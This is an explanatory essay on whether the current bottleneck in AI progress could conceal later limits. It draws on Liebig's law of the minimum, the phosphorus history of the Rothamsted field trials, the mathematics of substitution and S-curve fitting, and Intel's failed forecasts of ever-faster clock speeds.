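# Can today's AI bottleneck hide the limits that come after it?

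## What does it mean for one bottleneck to hide another limit?

Under the law of the minimum, a rule from nineteenth-century farm chemistry, the nutrient in shortest supply sets a crop's yield because no nutrient can stand in for another. Most people credit the rule to the German chemist Justus von Liebig, who set it out in 1855, but van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham (1999), in *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants*, trace it to an 1828 article by the agronomist Carl Sprengel. The rule applies to any process whose inputs cannot replace one another, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) may be such a process. AI forecasters mostly extend trends in computing power, data and scores on tests of ability. If one scarce input set the pace of those trends, we can learn little from them about the inputs that were plentiful, one of which can become the next bottleneck.

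A hectare of barley might have enough nitrogen in its soil for a yield of 3 tonnes and enough phosphorus for 5. The yield is then the smaller of the two, 3 tonnes. In this example, each extra 25 kilograms of nitrogen allows one more tonne.

| Extra nitrogen (kg) | Nitrogen allows (t) | Phosphorus allows (t) | Yield (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 25 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

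A farmer who has applied up to 50 kilograms of nitrogen sees yields rise in a perfectly straight line, and extending that line gives 6 tonnes at the next step. The actual yield is 5 tonnes, because phosphorus runs short. A neighbour with enough phosphorus for 9 tonnes would have recorded the same first three yields, so no statistical analysis of those yields can tell the two fields apart. Testing phosphate too early would not help either. While nitrogen limits the yield to 3 tonnes, extra phosphate changes nothing, and the farmer might reasonably conclude that phosphorus doesn't matter.

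At the start, nitrogen is the binding constraint, or bottleneck, because adding more of it raises output. Phosphorus is a slack constraint, meaning an input in surplus. It is also a hidden limit, because it will bind once the farmer has added enough nitrogen. The flattening of output at 5 tonnes is called saturation.

Real plants don't follow the pattern in the table exactly. Clayton, Lemanski and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way NxP fertilisation experiment on barley*, grew barley in pots under 36 combinations of nitrogen and phosphorus. Below a threshold of phosphorus, extra nitrogen did almost nothing for growth. Above it, nitrogen had a strong effect and more phosphorus had almost none. That is close to what Liebig's law predicts, and Paris (1992), in *The Return of von Liebig's "Law of the Minimum"*, found that the law fitted trials on maize and cotton better than two smoother formulas.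 But Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, show that the law is a crude approximation to the chemistry of growth, and in their comparison it fitted plant data worse than models in which two nutrients limit growth together. The difference matters to a forecaster because, under the strict law, yields stop rising abruptly, with no earlier sign of the limit. If the two shortages limit growth together, each dose of nitrogen adds a little less than the one before, and someone with precise enough records might notice.

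### Three ways for a limit to stay out of sight

The simplest way for one bottleneck to hide another limit is a surplus, as the table shows. At Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, a surplus hid the importance of phosphorus in one field for nearly four decades. According to Rothamsted Research's *Exhaustion Land*, some plots received phosphate or manure at various times between 1856 and 1901, others received none, and from 1902 to 1939 nobody fertilised any of them. In those years the old treatments made very little difference to the harvest, because the crop had no fresh nitrogen. In 1940 the staff began to spread nitrogen on every plot, and the yields diverged. *The importance of long-term experiments in agriculture* (Johnston and Poulton, 2018) gives mean barley yields for 1949 to 1963 of 1.8 tonnes per hectare on plots without phosphorus since 1856, compared with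 2.9 tonnes on plots with residues from before 1902.

Agronomists had meanwhile drawn the same mistaken conclusion as the farmer. Field trials had shown little benefit from old phosphate, laboratory work seemed to explain why, and the common view was that soil made it permanently unavailable to crops. *Phosphorus in agriculture* (Poulton and Johnston, 2019) describes how that view changed. In the very dry spring of 1949, the young barley grew so unevenly that the staff used the archived plans to mark out the old plots again. The best barley was on plots that had received phosphorus half a century earlier.

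A limit can also stay hidden while a stock runs down, as the same field shows. On the plots with residues, the yield rose to 4.2 tonnes in the early 1970s, the highest in the record, helped by a new variety and more nitrogen. By then most of the phosphorus that plants could use had gone. It had fallen from 60–70 milligrams per kilogram of soil in 1903 to 5–19 by 1965, and by 1985 it was 5–8 on the plots that had once received phosphate. The crop needs about 12 on this soil. By 1980–83 the yield had dropped to 2.7 tonnes. Phosphorus cannot account for all of that drop, since yields also fell from 1.8 to 1.1 tonnes on the plots that never received any. Still, the crop responded quickly when the staff applied fresh phosphate from 1986.

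Measuring the stock helps only if one measures the right part of it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular speciation and transformation of soil legacy phosphorus*, studied Chinese maize plots that went 27 years without phosphate, and estimated that reserves in the soil could keep the yield within 10 per cent of its starting level for about 20 of those years. Total phosphorus in the soil fell by only 10 per cent, but the most accessible portion fell by 55 per cent. Measurements can also err in the other direction, because routine soil tests miss some of the reserve, so a low reading can come years before any loss of yield. *Managing the reduction of soil phosphorus can prolong global reserves* reports that, across 225 trials in 21 countries, soils with a surplus take between 9 and 14 years to fall to the level that crops need, and the trend can look healthy during that time.

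Catch-up growth, in which a new component grows very fast from a small base, can also hide a limit. Suppose a company's computing budget triples every year, from 100 units to 300, 900 and 2,700, and it starts by spending 1 unit on a promising new kind of training. It can increase that spending tenfold each year, to 10, 100 and 1,000 units. The next tenfold increase would take 10,000 units, but the whole budget would be only 8,100. From about then on, the new component can grow no faster than the budget. During the tenfold years, observers would have seen rapid progress and might have missed both the ceiling on the new component and any weakness in the old one. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forecast from 2026, makes this argument about reinforcement learning, a stage of AI training. It estimates recent progress on one measure of ability at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly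 threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

### The yield and the nutrients of AI

To apply the field example to AI, we need a measure that corresponds to yield. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with agreed scoring. A benchmark score cannot pass 100 per cent, so it stops rising even if ability continues to improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure with no fixed maximum in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mainly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. For example, if a model completes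 nearly all tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and few of those that take a day, its horizon is two hours, however long the model itself takes.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that this measure grew about tenfold a year, which means it doubled about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human timings shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR can also run out of hard tasks to test models on. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set, the range for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

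These systems are mainly large language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, one small piece at a time, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works most easily on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result at once, such as a sum or a piece of code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that it may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

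Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual candidate for today's bottleneck. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks more than 3,700 models, puts scale at the centre of the history of AI progress in its overview, *AI scaling*. It also reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Many of the same chips can do inference, which means running trained models, so a developer that serves more customers may have less computing power left for training.

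The data for pretraining is text, code, images and recordings, much of which people produced over decades for other purposes. In that respect it resembles the phosphorus at Rothamsted, a stock that somebody else built up. The data for reinforcement learning consists of tasks with some way of scoring them, which developers have to make or buy.

Better algorithms for training and running models let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. They act more like a new variety of barley than like a nutrient, and a new variety can expose a hidden limit. In the 1960s and 1970s, Rothamsted's plots on chemical fertiliser yielded about as much as those on farmyard manure, although the manured soil held 2.5 times as much organic matter. Some people concluded that good yields did not depend on organic matter. Later varieties had more potential, and Johnston and Poulton report that in many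 of the experiments the soils with more organic matter now yield more. Better algorithms could likewise expose a limit in some input that makes no difference to today's models.

Experiments and the people who judge them are probably the hardest input to count. Testing an idea for a better method requires training trial models, which takes computing power, and someone must then decide whether the result means anything and what to try next. AI does a growing part of this work, but it may lag at the judging. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

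### The question, and what would count as a yes

In November 2026 METR also published a report on how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement"), one of the report's conclusions is that no bottleneck has been observed that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against a nearby limit, because if shortages blend, as Tang and Riley's plant data suggest, such a limit should already be slowing research slightly. But the amount of a slack input makes no difference yet, so we would expect not to observe a bottleneck there whether the input's ceiling is just ahead or far away.

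So there are two things to ask. Do the current trends in AI conceal limits? And if they do, could anyone tell beforehand?

Something will run out eventually, so the claim that today's bottleneck hides another limit has to mean more than that. Anyone making the claim should name the input and give some reason to think it will bind at a level the trend reaches within the forecast period. A farmer who plans on 4 tonnes doesn't need to worry about having enough phosphorus for 5. The lead time, which is the delay between deciding to expand an input and having more of it, also has to be longer than the surplus will last. If the merchant can deliver phosphate next week, the limit delays the farmer by a week. The result should also be large enough to see. For the time horizon, a reasonable mark would be a doubling time that stretches from under four months to eight or more and stays there for a year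 because the named input is short.

Foresight is harder to establish. It requires a method that would have identified the limit from data available at the time, early enough to cover the lead time. The method must also avoid predicting most of the limits that never arrive, and sceptics of a trend often fail at this. In January, a METR researcher published forecasts for 2026, then wrote a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the ones on software engineering already felt much too conservative.

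Agronomists have a way to find a limit that today's bottleneck hides. Poulton and Johnston could work out how much phosphorus a crop needs because staff gave the test plots enough nitrogen and potassium that neither limited the yield, then varied only the phosphorus. After that, a soil sample every three to five years was enough to warn a farmer before the harvest suffered. The method depends on being able to remove today's bottleneck on a small plot before everyone else does, and on the plot behaving like a farm.

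## Why can't the trend line itself reveal the next limit?

A forecaster without a test plot has to work from the record of past output. Let A and B stand for the output that each of two inputs would allow if the other were unlimited. As in the barley example, actual output Y is the smaller of the two:

Y = min(A, B)

As long as A is smaller than B, the forecaster learns only that B was never below Y, just as no one could distinguish the two barley fields by their first three yields. Suppose someone thinks B is equally likely to be 50, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and then sees Y reach 256. That rules out 50 and 100 but leaves 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely, and measuring Y more often or more accurately would not change that.

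Forecasters often test a curve by fitting it to part of the record and checking how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI compared candidate curves on unseen data in its study of whether AI progress had accelerated, and the method suits that question. But it would not reveal the next limit if today's bottleneck set the pace throughout the record, because the held-out data would contain no more information about that limit than the data used to fit the curve.

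Suppose input A starts at 1 and quadruples each year, while input B starts at 100 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each year.

| Year | A | B | Output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | |
| 1 | 4 | 150 | 4 | 4× |
| 2 | 16 | 225 | 16 | 4× |
| 3 | 64 | 338 | 64 | 4× |
| 4 | 256 | 506 | 256 | 4× |
| 5 | 1,024 | 759 | 759 | 3× |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1,139 | 1,139 | 1.5× |
| 7 | 16,384 | 1,709 | 1,709 | 1.5× |

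B's lead over A shrinks by a factor of 4/1.5, or about 2.67, every year, so a 100-fold lead lasts ln 100 / ln 2.67, or about 4.7 years. Until then, output grows by a factor of exactly 4 each year, and afterwards by a factor of 1.5. A forecaster who extends the trend from year 4 predicts 16,384 for year 7, nearly ten times the actual output.

Because of the logarithm in that formula, even a much larger surplus of B delays the kink only modestly. If B had started at 1,000 instead of 100, the kink would have come after 7 years, only about 2.3 years later. Raising B's growth from 1.5 to 2 times a year would have delayed it nearly as much, to 6.6 years. Faster growth in A brings the kink forward. If A grew 8 times a year, it would overtake B after about 2.75 years, and observers would see rapid progress right up to that point. Output would then be only about 305, compared with about 670 at the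 kink in the original case, because B would have had less time to grow.

### Prices don't show it either, unless buyers look ahead

Markets may also miss what the trend line misses. Finding the largest output that A and B allow is a simple case of linear programming, the mathematics of getting the most out of limited resources. Each constraint has a shadow price, which is how much output would rise if that constraint were loosened by one unit. At the best solution, any constraint with slack has a shadow price of zero, a result known as complementary slackness. *Complementary Slackness*, from Mexico's national university (UNAM), gives the theorem for linear programs, and lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin give the equivalent for problems where the quantity to optimise need not be linear.

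In year 4 of the example, one more unit of A would add one unit of output, and one more unit of B would add nothing, so their shadow prices are 1 and 0. These prices would be the same whether B stood at 300 or 3 million, so neither indicates how large the surplus of B is. After the kink the prices swap, and B's goes from 0 to 1 without having risen beforehand.

A market price can do better if buyers can acquire B early and hold it, as they can with land or a mine. Someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and expects a shortage in 4.7 years would pay about 64 per cent of what B will be worth once the shortage begins. Someone who expects it in 7 years would pay 51 per cent. Because buyers would pay this much so far ahead, a rising price for a plentiful, durable input deserves attention. But the buyers must have estimated B by some means other than the output record, and the price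 is only as accurate as their estimate. Some inputs, such as next year's expert judgement, also can't be stockpiled.

### When inputs can partly replace each other

Strict minimums are rare, and Tang and Riley's plant data already suggested that shortages can blend. Economists usually describe partial replacement with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. With two equally weighted inputs it is

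Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ falls towards 0, the formula approaches the minimum of A and B. At σ = 0.5 it simplifies to 2 / (1/A + 1/B). The table below uses the same A and B as before and shows the factor by which output grows each year.

| Year | Minimum | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
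|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.16 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.04 | 2.69 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 3.00 |

When the elasticity is below 1, its value determines how suddenly the trend bends. At σ = 0.5, output growth is always a weighted average of the growth rates of A and B. B's weight, A/(A + B), rises from 1 per cent at the start to 16 per cent after three years and 34 per cent after four. An analyst who measured B's contribution at the start would have found that it accounted for about 0.3 per cent of growth and might have stopped tracking it, much as agronomists dismissed old phosphate.

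The trend line does give some warning, because the doubling time of output lengthens from 6.1 months in the first year to 6.5 in the third and 7.2 in the fourth. Someone with accurate data could notice the change a year or two before B becomes the smaller input. Whether that is early enough depends on how long it takes to expand B. At σ = 0.2 there is practically no warning, because output still grows by a factor of 3.94 in year 4 and B becomes the smaller input during year 5.

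Whether the elasticity is below or above 1 matters even more. If B stopped growing and σ were 0.5, output could never exceed 2B, however much A grew. If σ were 2, output would have no ceiling and would keep rising as long as A did. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling either, but a fixed B permanently slows growth. In the last column of the table, growth is slow at first and then speeds up because A starts as a small part of the total and gradually becomes most of it.

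In principle, a forecaster could estimate the elasticity σ from past data. If output grows exactly as fast as A while B grows much more slowly, that suggests A and B are poor substitutes, which makes the trend riskier to extend. But the forecaster would need to know how much output a given amount of A should allow. Few people could say how much a tenfold increase in computing power should lengthen an AI model's time horizon, and without that number, weak returns to A look the same as a contribution from B. Much of the disagreement about automated AI research is about whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

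### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling of an S-curve

Many forecasters deal with limits by fitting an S-curve, most often the logistic. It starts out exponential, slows at a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Write E for the exponential that growth would follow without any limit, and L for the ceiling. The logistic curve is then

y = E / (1 + E/L)

which is the same as 1 / (1/E + 1/L). Apart from a factor of 2, this is the CES function with σ = 0.5 and the second input fixed at L. Anyone who fits a logistic curve has therefore assumed a particular elasticity and a second input that never grows, usually without meaning to.

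When the exponential E is at 5 per cent of the ceiling, the curve y equals E divided by 1.05, which is less than 5 per cent below E. When E reaches the ceiling, y is half of E. E grows twentyfold between those two points, or about 4.3 doublings. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the recent pace of METR's time horizons, that takes less than 16 months.

Early in an exponential trend, a forecaster may be unable to tell a ceiling of 200 from one of 2,000. When the exponential reaches 10, the curve with the lower ceiling is at 9.5 and the other is at 9.95. If each measurement can be off by 10 per cent, a few points won't separate them. When the exponential reaches 200, the curves are at 100 and 182. The difference is now obvious, but the lower curve is already halfway to its ceiling.

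Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that three perfectly accurate measurements would completely determine a logistic curve, but in practice measurements are noisy. According to *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), early data cannot determine the curve's ceiling, because growth at that stage is exponential. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling with data from the early and middle stages. Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate, but a good estimate of the ceiling requires late data, which estimate the growth rate poorly.

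Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker ran about 35,000 S-curve fits on simulated data to see how accurately part of a curve predicts its ceiling. Their rule of thumb, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is precise to better than 10 per cent, the error on the ceiling will be below 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, puts the confidence at 95 per cent.) This is useful for estimating where a mature process will end, but nearly useless for early warning, because growth has already begun to slow by the time half the curve is visible.

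These error estimates also assume that the true curve is logistic. In any S-curve, a damping term multiplies the growth rate, starting at 1 and falling to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic, it falls in a straight line from the beginning as output rises. Sandberg and colleagues consider another family in which it stays at exactly 1 until output reaches half the ceiling, and only then starts to fall. This resembles the minimum model, except that growth slows gradually instead of stopping abruptly. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest reaches half its ceiling, so even infinitely many noise-free measurements from before that point could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic to such data would still produce a definite ceiling, but the number would come from the choice of formula.

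A simulated epidemic is a more realistic case. A tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation time. In two runs with very different settings, total case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. The early cases contain little information about the larger group. New technologies can spread in the same way, since the first users may behave very differently from the majority.

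Knowing something about the mechanism ought to help, and Sandberg and colleagues ran a small test of this. In each of 500 trials, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its midpoint. The true ceiling was 1, and their average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. I would not put much weight on this result, because they began by assuming the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the average of that range is already 1.

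S-curves fitted to early data also tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that such fits tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Modis warns that fitting programs have the same bias towards a low ceiling. To compensate, Modis usually makes several fits and keeps the highest, but still produced a forecast for American Nobel laureates that was 18 per cent too low ten years later. One epidemic model from July 2020 predicted that infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times that, partly because the model left out later waves of infection. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to AI time horizons and put its midpoint in June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

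It is therefore sensible to treat an early S-curve estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, as Sandberg and colleagues suggest. But the estimate can be too high if damping is strong at the start and then eases.

### Is a long, steady trend evidence that limits get solved?

Given this record, one could argue that forecasters should stop looking for bends. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this case well. It accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but objects that people keep predicting that the bend is happening now. In countries with falling birth rates, for example, successive United Nations projections showed the decline levelling off almost at once, but the rates kept falling. The essay advises forecasters to model the process if they can, and otherwise to assume that the trend will last about as long again as it already has,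 a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. Counting from 2019, that gives AI progress another seven years on average, with a 22 per cent chance that it lasts less than two more years.

The 22 per cent comes from a formula by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, in which the chance of surviving at least a further Y times the present age is 1/(1 + Y). For two more years on top of seven, that chance is 7/9, or 78 per cent, leaving a 22 per cent chance of ending sooner. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives a good reason to take such formulas seriously. Suppose that something has a fixed chance of ending each year, but we have no idea how large that chance is. Every year it survives is evidence that the chance is small, so our estimate of its remaining life should grow, even though the thing itself hasn't changed. This still holds if the yearly risk is increasing, provided that it increases no faster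 than some power of time, but the expected remaining life is shorter. If the risk grows in proportion to age, Ord's formulas imply that a seven-year-old trend has a median of 2.9 years left and a 40 per cent chance of ending within two. If the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age, the Lindy effect disappears.

Gott also tested the method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his article appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95 per cent range. But Ord shows that predicting "as long again" for everything, at every age, will be too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true lifespans are. This holds even for human beings, although the rule gives a ninety-year-old another ninety years. So a good average record does not make the rule a good guide to any one trend.

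Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the rule applies only when the phenomenon has no identifiable time scales. Knowing that something has lasted seven years rules out every total lifetime shorter than seven years but doesn't change the relative odds of the longer ones. The output record had the same effect for B. The relative odds beyond the cut-off come entirely from what the forecaster already believed.

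A surplus that growth is using up does have a time scale. In the example, a forecaster might know the growth rates of A and B but not the size of the starting surplus, which could be anything from 1 to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. The kink is then equally likely to come at any time in the first 14.1 years. After 4 years of steady growth the median time remaining is 5 years, after 8 years it is 3, and after 12 years it is 1, whereas Lindy's law would give 4, 8 and 12. The longer the trend has lasted, the less time it probably has left, the opposite of what the law predicts.

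This assumes that nobody expands B in the meantime. People do respond to shortages, and one counter-argument is that a long trend proves they respond well. I think that is sound when the trend has already got past several different limits. Under Laplace's rule of succession, n successes with no failure leave a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt fails, so a trend that had overcome five limits would have one chance in seven of failing at the sixth. But a trend's age can be a poor guide to how many limits it has met. If the same input has been scarce throughout a seven-year trend, nobody's ability to expand the others has been tested. For those inputs n is 0, and Laplace's rule gives a one-half chance of failure.

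Extrapolating the trend also assumes that the next limit will resemble the earlier ones. If people solve the easy problems first, as they tend to, the risk of failure rises with each success. The airspeed record, another of Astral Codex Ten's examples, climbed through three or four generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no one had enough reason to pay for the next. After three replacements, Laplace's rule would have given an 80 per cent chance of a fourth.

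The trend line can also hide good news. Modis describes long growth as a chain of S-curves, each starting as the last one fills up, and calculates that the handover is smoothest when the new process is about 3 per cent complete and the old one about 90 per cent. At that point the new process would be hard to see in the total. So a forecaster who finds a limit close ahead, and no sign of a replacement in the output, still can't conclude that growth will stop. To judge that, the forecaster would have to look at the inputs and the candidate replacements, and ask how long each would take to expand.

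## Why did forecasts of ever-faster processors fail?

Chip engineers in the late 1990s had more than a trend line to forecast from. They knew the inputs to a faster processor and had equations for most of them, and an engineer at Intel, the largest manufacturer, had worked out which input would run short. The industry kept forecasting faster processors anyway, until October 2004, when Intel cancelled one and the trend stopped.

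The trend was in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Intel's 8088 of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz, or 5 million steps a second. The fastest chip still in Intel's plans in October 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion steps a second. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, reports that clock speeds rose more than 750-fold in 25 years.

### How transistors shrank without overheating

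A processor is made of transistors, tiny electrical switches that designers combine into gates. Each gate does one simple logical operation and gives off a little heat every time it switches. More gates switching more often should make a chip hotter, and the heat would eventually destroy it.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed a way round this. Engineers should shrink every dimension of the transistor by the same factor and lower the voltage in proportion. The power that a patch of chip turns into heat is the product of four things: the number of gates on it, the capacitance of each gate (the charge it has to move per volt), the clock speed, and the square of the voltage. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through the product for a typical shrink factor of 1.4:

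| Quantity | Change when dimensions and voltage shrink 1.4 times |
|---|---|
| Gates per unit of area | × 1.96 |
| Capacitance per gate | × 0.71 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1.0 |

Each generation of chips could therefore have twice as many gates, running 40 per cent faster, without giving off more heat per unit area. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, could not have lasted for decades without this scaling.

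If the voltage stayed the same while everything else in the table changed, power per unit of area would double each generation. Manufacturers did roughly this in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they kept the supply at 5 volts so that chips would work with the rest of the computer. They then began to lower it, and by 2001 it was about 1.2 volts for fast processors. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, that reduction alone cut switching power about 17-fold, but designers could make it only once.

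The scaling rules left out leakage. A transistor is supposed to block current when the voltage on its control terminal is below a threshold, but a little gets through. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that this behaviour does not scale as desired. When engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold, or the switch becomes slow. Leakage grows tenfold for every 80 to 100 millivolts they lower the threshold.

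While transistors were large and thresholds high, leakage hardly mattered. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, estimated that with thresholds falling 15 per cent a generation from 450 millivolts, leakage power would rise about fivefold each generation, while switching power, according to the theory, stayed constant. If leakage begins at 0.1 per cent of switching power, it reaches 0.5 per cent after one generation, 2.5 per cent after two and 12.5 per cent after three. A designer could still treat that as a nuisance, but after four generations leakage is more than 60 per cent of switching power.

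### The forecasts rose as the limit came closer

In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Yu (1996), who ran Intel's microprocessor business, compared the company's 1989 predictions with what had happened since. Intel had predicted that processors would run at 150 MHz in 1996 and 250 MHz in 2000. They reached 200 MHz in 1996, and Yu raised the forecast for 2000 to 900 MHz. For 2006, Yu forecast 4 GHz and 350 million transistors.

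Clock speed doubled about every three years between the 5 MHz chip of 1979 and the 200 MHz chip of 1996. It then doubled every year and a half, and by February 2002 Intel's fastest processor ran at 2.2 GHz. *The Increase in Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002) reported the 2.2 GHz speed, along with an experimental Intel module that had reached 10 GHz at room temperature.

In 2000, engineers at IBM, AMD, Intel and Motorola hoped to reach 10 GHz by 2011, according to BetaNews' *Target 2011* (2000). That July, a notice on a French Linux site, *Le processeur 10 Ghz ... n'est pas pour tout de suite* (2000), gave the same date as Intel's forecast, and its writer complained that this was too slow to keep up with Moore's law. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported that in December Intel shortened its forecast to between five and ten years. In a conference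 address two months later, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), the Intel engineer Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz and a billion transistors for 2010.

The industry also published a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, whose 2001 edition had more than 800 contributors. That edition projected clock speeds of about 4 GHz in 2004, 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016 (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). According to a presentation by Japan's roadmap committee (STRJ, 2009), the 2007 edition cut these projections sharply, to 4.7 GHz in 2007 with growth of about 8 per cent a year, or at most 1.25 times per technology generation, and the 2008 update kept that rate. Even the reduced rate would have meant about 9 GHz by 2016, and the 2011 edition lowered it again, to about 4 per cent a year.

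| Forecast made in | By | For the year | Clock speed forecast (GHz) | Fastest PC processors that year (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Intel | 1996 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 1989 | Intel | 2000 | 0.25 | over 1 |
| 1996 | Yu | 2006 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2000 | Intel | 2011 | 10 | about 4 |
| 2001 | Gelsinger | 2010 | 20–30 | about 4 |
| 2001 | Industry roadmap | 2016 | 28.8 | about 4 |
| 2007 | Industry roadmap | 2016 | about 9 | about 4 |

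Yu's forecast looks excellent only by luck. Processor speed rose much faster than Yu expected, reached the limit early, and was still there in 2006.

### What Borkar saw in 1999

Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research laboratory, noted that the trend forecasters were extending, a doubling of clock speed each generation, exceeded the rise of about 43 per cent that the scaling rules predicted. Most of the extra speed came from processor design. A processor breaks each instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and the clock can tick only as fast as the slowest stage allows. Designers had divided the work into more, shorter stages and found faster circuits for each one.

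This extra speed came without a matching cut in voltage, so chips ran hotter. Chips from the mid-1990s already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. Chips were also getting bigger, by about 25 per cent a generation. Borkar calculated that a doubled clock speed, a voltage 30 per cent lower, about a third more capacitance per unit of area and a larger chip would together multiply power by about 1.6 each generation. If these trends continued, a leading chip would go from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling.

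Borkar concluded that if the trends continued, delivering power and removing heat would be the main limits on performance. He published this in the summer of 1999, when clock speeds were still increasing, five years before Intel's cancellation. He measured an input that was still in surplus, the capacity to remove heat cheaply, and asked how fast designers were using it up.

Shorter pipeline stages were a second source of growth that was running out. Kahng splits the doubling of clock speed per generation into two equal factors, 1.4 times from smaller transistors and 1.4 times from doing less work per clock tick. Engineers measure the length of a tick in delays of a standard gate. The roadmap's figure was 24 to 26 delays for the technology of 2001, and Kahng put the practical minimum at 14 to 16. That left about a generation and a half of growth from shortening the stages. The 2001 roadmap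 therefore stopped forecasting a doubling per generation, but it still forecast that clock speeds would double about every three years until 2010.

Borkar did not forecast, though, that manufacturers would limit power by no longer raising clock speed. The same equation allows several ways to keep power down, and Borkar expected manufacturers to stop enlarging chips and keep lowering the voltage. With a chip about 15 millimetres across, power would stay near 100 watts, close to the 120 watts or so where processors did settle.

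### October 2004

Intel planned to release a 4 GHz Pentium 4 by the end of 2004, then delayed it to early 2005. On 14 October 2004 it cancelled the chip, kept the 3.8 GHz version, and promised more on-chip memory and processors with two cores (two complete processors on one piece of silicon). London (2004), in *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*, described the decision as the end of a 30-year strategy. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, told Gibson (2004), in *Intels Barrett*, that running more transistors faster produced too much heat, and that the company called the change "the right-hand turn".

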